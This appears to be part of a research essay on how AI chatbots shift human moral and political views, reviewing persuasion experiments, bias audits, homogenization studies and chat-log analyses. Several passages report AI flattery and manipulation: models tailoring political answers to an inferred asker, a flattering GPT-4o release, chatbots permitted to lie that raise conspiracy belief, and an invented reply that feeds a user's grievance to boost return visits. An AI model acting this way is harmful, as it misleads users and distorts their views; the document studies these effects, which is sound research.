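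The distinction also answers part of the worry that a machine cannot be a sincere dissenter. In another example, Rahij jokes to Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up her statistics. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She did not need Rahij to be sincere, or even to know anything about her paper. In the same way, a question about pigs can expose an inconsistency in someone's views even if nobody asks it sincerely. Sincerity may still affect whether people bother to think about the question.

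### What counts as changing one's own mind

Suppose a man stops eating pork after talking to a chatbot. It may have argued for vegetarianism so fluently that he gave in, in which case it persuaded him of a view that somebody built into it. Or he may have always objected to cruelty and learned that sows on some farms spend weeks in crates too narrow to turn round in, in which case he corrected a factual belief and kept his values. Or he may have noticed that he could not justify treating pigs so differently from his dog, and decided that pigs' interests count for more than he had thought. This is the only one of the three cases in which he revised a value by his own reflection.

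*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how AI use can disempower people, sets out criteria for telling distorted values from genuine moral learning. In genuine learning, the user thinks about the AI's perspective, integrates it, and feels that the new view represents their own values. The criteria are sensible, but a skilfully persuaded person might also feel that the new view was their own.

Experiments can test why a chatbot changed people's moral views without relying on how the change felt to them. If the chatbot persuaded them, one with the opposite instructions should move similar people the other way. If it corrected a factual belief, their moral view should change back when they learn that the correction was wrong. If it helped them reflect, people who start with different views should not all end up where the chatbot's makers wanted, and they should be able to explain their new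 view and still hold it after learning how the chatbot worked. Most experiments so far test persuasion or factual correction.

### Chatbots with a moral theory built in

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One used deontological reasoning, which is based on rules and holds that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm. The other used utilitarian reasoning, which favours whatever does the most good overall.

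The study's 124 participants answered the same 20 dilemmas on three occasions. In ten, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two theories conflicted. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to outweigh the harm, and the act was wrong under both theories. Participants first answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then answered. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

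The mixture of dilemmas yields a separate score for each kind of reasoning, through a method called process dissociation. If someone rejects the harmful act in a share *a* of the cases where the theories agree and a share *d* of the cases where they disagree, then

outcome score = a − d

rule score = d / (1 − outcome score)

Suppose a woman rejects the act in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree and five of the ten where they disagree. Her outcome score is 0.4 and her rule score is 0.83. If she later rejects it in only three of the ten cases where they disagree, her outcome score rises to 0.6 and her rule score falls slightly, to 0.75.

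The table gives the average scores on a standardised scale, where zero is the average across everyone and all three occasions.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

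Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory, and about three-quarters of the rise remained two weeks later. By then the groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.73 on the outcome score. A difference of 0.73 means that a random person who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot would have a higher outcome score than a random person from the other group about 70% of the time.

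This experiment had no group without a chatbot, but repeated testing alone would not have moved the two groups in different directions. A bigger problem is that participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they decided with the chatbot and repeated it. The lasting shift could then partly reflect remembered answers instead of a new way of thinking.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, looked for effects beyond the dilemmas. After the conversations, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and said how far they agreed with each and whether they would vote for it. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with a group that had no chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimated that this rise lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all of them.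 Agreement fell by an estimated 0.52 points out of seven for a right to abortion, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination and 0.31 for allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

These policies have little in common politically, but they were all new. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing harm than about allowing it, and so prefer to leave things as they are. If so, a company that gave its assistant firm moral rules, perhaps to make it safe, could make its users more resistant to reform in general. But the estimates assume that people's rule scores caused their views on the policies, and caution might instead explain both the high scores and the dislike of new policies. The estimates also cover only one way the chatbot might affect policy views, and other effects could offset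 it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to shift the same people's moral judgments in both directions. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, using a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly argued for leniency if they had rated the act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five. They discussed another four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

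For the acts that people had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. For the other acts, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although this is based on only 26 people. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and extreme ratings also tend to drift there when people answer twice. The average for the control cases would not reveal this drift, because upward and downward changes would cancel out, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation.

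Participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the influence, but they could have noticed that a chatbot was arguing a case and liked it anyway. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently than their moral ratings.

### Whether people reject machines that moralise

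Kenward and Sinclair expected people to dismiss a machine with progressive morals, because people resent those who set a moral example. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people might instead be receptive to it. People often resist moral arguments because they suspect the speaker of a hidden motive, and they may suspect a machine less. The results of both Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues favour this view.

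But neither experiment involved criticising the participants. They could decide that someone in a dilemma may do harm for a greater good, or condemn an imaginary manager, without feeling guilty or giving anything up. Kenward and Sinclair, by contrast, were thinking of people who fly a lot and don't want to be criticised for it. The participants had also volunteered to talk to the chatbot. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain raised the same point about experiments in which chatbots persuade voters, and added that nobody had measured how people voted.

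*Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (2025) comes closer to testing the prediction. It reports that 101 people were less committed to eating meat after talking to ChatGPT about it. They believed less strongly that meat is necessary and natural, but just as strongly that it is normal and nice. So people did not simply dismiss what ChatGPT said on a subject that involved their own behaviour. The pattern also suggests that facts caused much of the change, since whether people need meat is largely a question about nutrition, while facts about nutrition don't change how meat tastes. However, the study compared people's answers before and after the conversation, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their answers.

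It may be easier to change what people say about meat than what they eat. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* reviews the most rigorous trials and concludes that no message or method is a well-validated way to get people to eat less meat and other animal products. To change what people eat, a chatbot would have to work better than the approaches tested in those trials.

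### Correcting facts that support a moral view

The best-known evidence that chatbots can change entrenched beliefs is about factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with some of them for three rounds, using evidence that addressed their reasons. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth among those it argued with, and the effect was still there two months later.

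The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and again show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

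Later experiments suggest that these conversations work because of the evidence they present. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most versions still worked. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One chatbot tailored its arguments to the information behind each person's belief, and another to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them, so appealing to values seems to have added little.

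Chatbots may also have the advantage of speed. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, researchers had 789 Americans talk to a chatbot about the conspiracy theories already spreading (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories before people become attached to them.

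Factual corrections can also change whose interests people care about. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand summarises an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to debunk the theory, and talking with it made participants believe the theory less. Those who began with an unfavourable opinion of Jews also came to view them more favourably. This is a moral change, even though the chatbot argued only about facts. Someone who hates a group because he thinks it secretly runs the banks has a reason to stop once he learns that it doesn't.

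The same method can spread falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. That instruction would help less with moral views, because a chatbot can mislead people about a moral question by choosing which true facts to mention.

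### Giving and prejudice

AI can also change how people treat others. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments in which appeals written by a language model raised at least as much money for charity as appeals written by people, and sometimes more. The researchers measured actual donations, which are better evidence than stated intentions. They do not know why the model's appeals sometimes worked better. The prose may simply have been more polished, with fewer typing errors, which would not give people a better reason to donate.

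Chatbots seem to reduce hostility between political camps mainly through the information they give rather than through friendliness. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some people talked to a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of the other party, and others to one that discussed cats and dogs. The pet chatbot was about as friendly and slightly more empathetic, but the political one gave people much more information that contradicted their stereotypes. AI can also help people talk to each other. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) cites a study in Afghanistan in which an AI system reduced prejudice by guiding online discussions between ethnic groups.

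Persuasion of this kind does not require AI, however. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot brought Americans' views on the war in Ukraine closer together, and that the effect persisted for a month. But in a second experiment, on immigration, paid human persuaders and a fixed text worked about as well as the chatbot. On this evidence, AI's main advantage may be that it is cheap and always available. By contrast, the ten-minute conversations that reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami needed trained canvassers to go door to door.

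### Groups that reason with an AI mediator

Moral attitudes also change when people argue with one another. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people spend days discussing an issue, usually have between 50 and 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could extend this kind of discussion to far more people by summarising, translating and moderating. They add that AI should make information easier to get without making the thinking easier, because people change their preferences by working through disagreement.

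The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that might express the group's common ground.
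3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these rankings as votes in a simulated election, and shows the group the winners.
5. Members rank the statements themselves and criticise the one that comes first.
6. The system uses their criticisms to write new statements, and they vote again.

In experiments published in 2024 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. They were also less divided after the process. The first statement weighted minority and majority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statement revised after the criticisms gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. This is the opposite of what Kenward and Sinclair feared. Designers could also deliberately give minorities extra weight by changing how the system counts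 predicted votes. In an earlier version, the researchers tried a rule that considered only the member who disagreed most.

Critics doubt that this is deliberation in the full sense. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's aim of having people reason freely together. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without understanding the choices behind it (MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*). But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it.

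Nobody built a position on the voting age into the Habermas Machine, and the reasons came from other members of the group, so the shifts it produced are closer to reflection than those in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. But two people can accept the same carefully worded statement without either having revised a value, and a minority can get a sentence into the statement without persuading anyone.

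The DeliberationBench project uses human deliberation as a standard for judging AI. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* points out that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. It proposes that AI should influence people as a good discussion with other citizens would. In the project's experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier polls where people had discussed the same proposals with one another.

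This is encouraging, but it compares average shifts, so it cannot show whether individuals reached their new views by thinking. It might also reward an assistant for leading people to conclusions that groups of today's citizens have already reached, while a reformer far ahead of those groups would count as a bad influence.

### The closest test of reflection

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested assistants that weren't arguing for a position. They had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each involving a conflict between someone's own interests and other people's. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

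For the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think and never to recommend an action or promote a value. The other quarter read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the post.

Compared with the fixed text, all three models shifted people towards personal interests, mainly ambition and success, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The researchers did not find that people cared less about others in absolute terms. By the third dilemma, which everyone did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. People's rankings of their values had not become noticeably more alike.

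The shift may be partly due to extra time, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text. But three companies' models, all told to be neutral, moved people in almost the same direction. A neutral assistant still has to choose which considerations to raise, and these models may have raised similar ones. A shift that fades before the next decision could still matter to someone who asks an assistant about every decision.

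Rahman and colleagues did not ask participants whether they endorsed the shift, so even this experiment does not show people revising a value through their own reflection. A fuller test would have people spend several weeks discussing a moral question that matters to them with an assistant of the kind Lara and Deckers proposed. Months later, researchers would ask participants to explain their view, show them how the assistant had chosen its questions, and check whether they still held that view. The researchers would also check whether participants had moved in different directions. Until someone runs such a test, the strongest claim for reflective change rests on the finding that people can change deeply held views when they hear good reasons, which is also true when humans do the persuading.

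### Whether a burst of change would end in another freeze

If AI did speed up moral change by moving people towards a built-in view, the faster change might not last. Suppose the public's average rating of some reform is 30 out of 100 and the leading assistants in effect push people towards 70. If people close 30% of the remaining distance each year, the average rises by 12 points in the first year but by only about half a point in the tenth. Supporters of the reform might call those ten years a moral revolution, but afterwards opinion would move mainly when the companies changed their models. Similarly, in Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant whose picture of its users never changes slows their response to new conditions.

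Some of the evidence suggests that AI would not fix people's views permanently. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. People whose views AI has changed can apparently change them again if someone presents the opposing case. Lyu and colleagues' participants lost part of their new inclination within two weeks. A freeze would therefore require continued pressure from AI and a scarcity of opposing arguments.

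If a few companies supply most of the world's moral advice, their models could push many people toward the same views. Competition would help only if the models differed, and the three that Rahman and colleagues tested pushed people in the same direction. In the 2024 experiments, the Habermas Machine drew its reasons from the participants, so its conclusions could change whenever they had something new to say. People could not change the conclusions of an advisor with fixed views in this way, however good those views were at the start.

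A Socratic assistant would be safer, because its users could answer its questions in different ways. But someone would still have to decide what it asks. If it asked millions of people about pigs and none about prisoners, attitudes to pigs might change within a few years while attitudes to prisoners hardly changed.

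## Audits of what assistants say and records of what users ask

If the leading assistants all asked users about pigs but never about prisoners, users' views might shift in the same direction without anyone intending it. Researchers can check part of this without recruiting participants by putting the same questions to many models and comparing the answers. They can also study records of chatbot conversations to see whether the subjects people raise become less varied over time.

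### Political views

The simplest audit gives a model a political questionnaire written for people. The results are fragile. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) notes that small changes in wording, such as asking whether the model "disagrees or agrees", can change its answer.

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. A language model graded the resulting texts on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue got the same grade, that grade counted as its default stance, even if it was neutral. All eight models tested had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues, and these stances were very similar across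 models. On 20 issues for which the study compared the models with American voters, all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

Some of this similarity is welcome. The issues included domestic violence and racial discrimination, and few people would want assistants to differ about those. But the public is divided on most of the issues.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used the same method on six newer models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They asked for texts in Swedish on 107 policy proposals and scored each model on each proposal from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support). The table shows how closely each model's scores rose and fell with those of the other five, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

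| Model | Average correlation with the other five | Proposals on which most texts were balanced | Proposals on which most texts gave only the case in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.82 | 43 | 27 |
| Claude | 0.82 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 11 | 38 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT | 0.77 | 77 | 2 |
| Grok | 0.63 | 9 | 50 |

Four of the models had very similar profiles, while GPT usually gave balanced answers. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other five averaged +0.83. A user who consulted both Grok and Claude would therefore find some disagreement.

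The models may look more alike than they are because they followed the prompts' wording in similar ways. A supposedly neutral prompt could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already leans towards yes, and no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite directions. Another language model graded the responses, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its grades against human ones.

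A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. The models answered more like Democrats on 70–77% of them. That share fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person behind a question that didn't identify the asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models' usual lean to the left is partly sycophancy toward such a person.

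This makes it harder to choose between the predictions of homogenization and entrenchment. People who reveal nothing about themselves would get similar answers from most assistants, so their opinions could become more alike. Those who mention their politics would get answers that suit them, which could make their opinions firmer, and this group should grow as assistants remember more about their users. However, Törnberg and Schimmel used survey questions, and a stated identity might have less effect when users ask for an essay or advice.

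### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

In audits of moral judgement, researchers can compare a model's answers with the full spread of human answers to the same case, which is an advantage over many political audits. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dispute as people had given. When nearly everyone on the forum agreed, the models agreed too. On the most divided disputes, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. If the forum split evenly, a model with a gap that large would call the behaviour acceptable either 84% or 16% of the time. The models usually settled on one verdict, mostly "acceptable".

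Users of such a model would not learn that other people were divided. If a hundred people with the same quarrel each consulted the forum, they would see both views, but most of them would get the same answer from the model.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in all the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. Style may explain part of this gap. A commenter may tell a story about her brother where a model names a principle, and a program that looks for values would find more variety in the stories.

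Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, reduced the problem of style by having people and models choose their reasons from the same list, which included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and gratitude. Across 500 short cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on the verdict 91% of the time, and the human annotators 88%. The gap was larger for reasons. In cases of everyday morality, the researchers divided the number of reasons two annotators shared by the number of different reasons they gave between them. If one person cited harm and honesty and another cited harm and justice, they would score 0.33. The average was 0.69 among the models and 0.42 among people. There were only five human annotators, and a larger, more varied group might have differed even more.

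Someone who asks a second assistant for another opinion on a quarrel will therefore often get the same verdict and the same reasons.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies differed systematically in how much weight they gave to each kind of moral concern. Most gave more weight than the average American to the concerns that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise. More capable models were further from the American average.

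### How similar is too similar

The best-known claim that assistants give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They had more than 70 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and reported 25 of the models in detail. The requests came from real conversations and included, for example, requests for a motto or a product description. To compare two answers, they used a program to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. A score of 1 means the texts are practically the same, and unrelated texts score near 0.

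Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the original answers and collected new ones. The 0.8 figure is far above the score of about 0.1 for answers to two different requests, partly because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity came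 from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

The two groups of metaphors did not hold up either. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could obtain, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% compared it to weaving, with many other comparisons mixed in. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried. This corrects the description of the answers, but they were still hardly varied.

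Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but dropped the results because they suspected chatbots had written most submissions. If they were right, the lack of a human comparison is a small sign of homogenization.

They also showed that much of the sameness is a default that prompting can change. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. In moral advice, the equivalent would be to ask for an unusual view of one's quarrel, which few people are likely to do when upset.

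### Whether training on ratings narrows the range

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on language, perspectives and reasoning, and describe two ways that training makes models' answers more alike. Models learn to predict the next word, which favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes answers more useful but less varied in style and expression.

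Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy formula shows how the second step could work on moral views. Suppose a base model gives four equally common answers to the question of what a son owes his ageing father, and raters prefer one of them to each of the others 60% of the time. With strong training (a β of 5), that answer's share rises from 25% to 72%. The other three share the remaining 28%, although raters chose each of them over the favourite 40% of the time. Real training has further steps, so this is only an illustration.

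People may well prefer the more conventional answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from different cultures judged morals written for stories. Among morals written by people, they favoured those from their own culture. But they preferred morals written by language models to human ones in every condition, even though the models' morals were more alike across languages. The models drew heavily on widely shared values, such as security, and less on contested ones, such as power. Raters choosing the answers they like best could therefore train a model that represents none of their cultures very well.

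Automated stand-ins for human raters add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed, so they are least reliable as a training signal on the questions where variety matters most.

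These audits and records do not measure how much the range of a model's moral views shrinks during training. The obvious test is to compare a model before and after it is trained on ratings, but *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports that questionnaires do not work on base models because their answers vary too much with the wording. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found differences between companies' models that are consistent with training shaping moral views, but could not establish the cause.

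### Minority opinions in summaries

Assistants also tell people what others think. When thousands of people comment on a proposed law, officials may read only a summary. Enríquez and colleagues expect language models to replace the teams who now write these summaries. If a summary leaves out a minority's views, its comments may have no effect.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well 18 models summarise people's opinions. They trained a separate model on 3,600 human judgements to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented a particular person's opinion. They collected 1,000 opinions on American tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked contributors whether their own view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in a minority than for everyone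 else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

People can misjudge whether they are in a minority, so Zhu and colleagues also used a program to find opinions whose content differed from the rest. One contributor, for example, supported tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap almost disappeared for an equal number of randomly chosen opinions, so the size of the group did not explain it.

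Fewer than one in ten people in either minority group were also in the other. Those who felt alone often said fairly ordinary things, but hesitantly, and the summaries may have left out their opinions because they were unsure. This resembles Kuran's village, where people who privately share a doubt do not know how common it is. A summary that dropped hesitant opinions would help keep such a doubt hidden.

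The gaps are modest, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48). The results also depend on the system's design. The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised its first draft, whereas nobody could correct the summaries in this study.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

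Similar outputs from assistants do not prove that users are coming to think alike, since people can ignore what they read. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style since language models spread. But this mainly shows that people use the models to write, and people can express opposite views in the same style.

Qiu and colleagues looked for effects on users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year through a website that offered free access. They reasoned that if the feedback loop in their model is real, the subjects people raise should become less varied, especially after each new version arrives. The analysis went as follows:

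1. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", which came to about 5.4 million in all.
2. A clustering program arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the trunk.
3. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.
4. The researchers measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages for each period.
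5. They tested whether the trend in diversity bent on the dates when the website switched to a new version of the model.

To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

Suppose a tree has 100 concepts in ten branches of ten, and one branch is about animals. Fur and divorce are in different branches, so the smallest branch that contains both is the whole tree, and T/B is 1. Fur and zoos are both in the animal branch, so T/B is 10. Diversity would be 1 if every pair were like fur and divorce, and 0.5 if every pair were like fur and zoos. With half the pairs of each kind, the average T/B is 5.5 and diversity is 0.63. If users talked only about fur, diversity would be 0.

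The measure doesn't reflect what people think about a subject. If half of users attacked fur farming and the other half defended it, diversity would be 0, just as if all of them had attacked it. If users discussed all 100 subjects but all agreed on every one, diversity would be close to 1.

The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all subjects, diversity fell with both models. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains why the trends on moral and political subjects differed so much.

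On the researchers' main measure of diversity, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes for which they had data. They take this as a hint that the version changes caused the shift, since most other influences on what people ask change gradually. But at the last one, a later version of GPT-3.5, only two of their six diversity measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one showed a rise that was almost significant. The method can also mislead when another event, such as a big news story, happens at about the same time as a version change.

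A new version could change the trend in what users ask without any feedback loop. If it refused more political requests than the old one, users would soon stop making them, even if their opinions stayed the same.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest users individually, to rule out new people joining the site as the cause of the results. They allowed for each person's habits, language and stage of use. All six measures suggested that a person's concepts became less diverse after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = .07) in a test of just 181 people. All six measures also draw on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

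People can change what they ask a chatbot without changing what they believe. A woman who stops asking about assisted dying may have made up her mind, found a friend to talk to, or lost the father she was worried about. Her attitude could also stay fixed while she asked about more and more subjects. WildChat can show that people are asking about fewer subjects, but not that anyone's attitudes have frozen. A narrower range of subjects would still matter for moral change, because people seldom reconsider a subject that never comes up.

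### Data that companies could use

AI companies could settle several of these questions with data they already have. To find out whether training on ratings narrows a model's moral range, a company could test its own model just before and just after that training, putting the disputes Russo and colleagues used to each version many times. Any fall in the variety of verdicts and reasons would be due to the training. Raters' individual choices, before the company pools them, would show which minority views disappear.

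Companies also test new versions on randomly chosen groups of users, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a company kept two such groups on different versions for several months, a news event would affect both equally, and any lasting difference between them would come from the model. Qiu and colleagues think companies are well placed to run such studies. The researchers would need to record the positions users took as well as the subjects they raised. A similar experiment could switch off memory for some users to see whether people whose assistants remember their politics move further apart.

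Chat logs contain only what people type, so the best evidence would combine them with surveys. With users' consent, a company could ask about their moral attitudes before the experiment and again a year later, including attitudes they never discussed with the assistant. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies to volunteers, which Qiu and colleagues also suggest. Moral conversations are among the most private, so a company would have good reason to publish only totals and averages. Outsiders would need some way to check its calculations, because the company would benefit from finding that its product does no harm.

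## Engagement or preference satisfaction: which one would cause the freeze

Companies could use data of this kind to learn whether their assistants are slowing moral change, but they would also need to know why. There are two rival diagnoses. According to the engagement diagnosis, companies cause the problem by rewarding whatever keeps people coming back, which flattery does well, and an assistant that gave people what they want on reflection would be harmless. According to the preference diagnosis, a company could stop chasing use and still cause a freeze, because what people sincerely want depends on the morality they already have, and an assistant that served their wishes perfectly would tend to preserve it.

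If optimizing for engagement would cause the freeze, companies only need to measure people's wishes better to prevent it. If satisfying preferences would cause it, assistants would sometimes have to raise moral considerations that users don't want to hear, and somebody would have to choose which ones.

### One question and three replies

Suppose a man's cleaner breaks her wrist and misses two weeks of work. She asks him for part of her usual pay and he refuses. He then asks an assistant whether that was wrong, and it could reply in one of three ways:

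- **Grievance:** He was right. Some cleaners take advantage of kind employers, and the assistant offers to go through other people who may be taking advantage of him.
- **Reassurance:** His decision was reasonable, and most people in his position would have done the same.
- **Challenge:** Two weeks without pay may have left her short of rent. What would he expect from his own employer if he broke his wrist?

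The table gives invented scores for each reply, averaged over many users with similar questions.

| Reply | Users who return within a week | Rating straight away (out of 10) | Users who are glad of the reply a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 60% | 7.1 | 35% |
| Reassurance | 50% | 8.4 | 55% |
| Challenge | 40% | 6.3 | 70% |

Training an assistant to increase return visits would favour the grievance reply, training it on immediate ratings would favour reassurance, and training it on approval a month later would favour the challenge. With these numbers, engagement looks like the cause of the freeze, because a company could get the reply most likely to make the man reconsider just by waiting a month before asking whether he approved.

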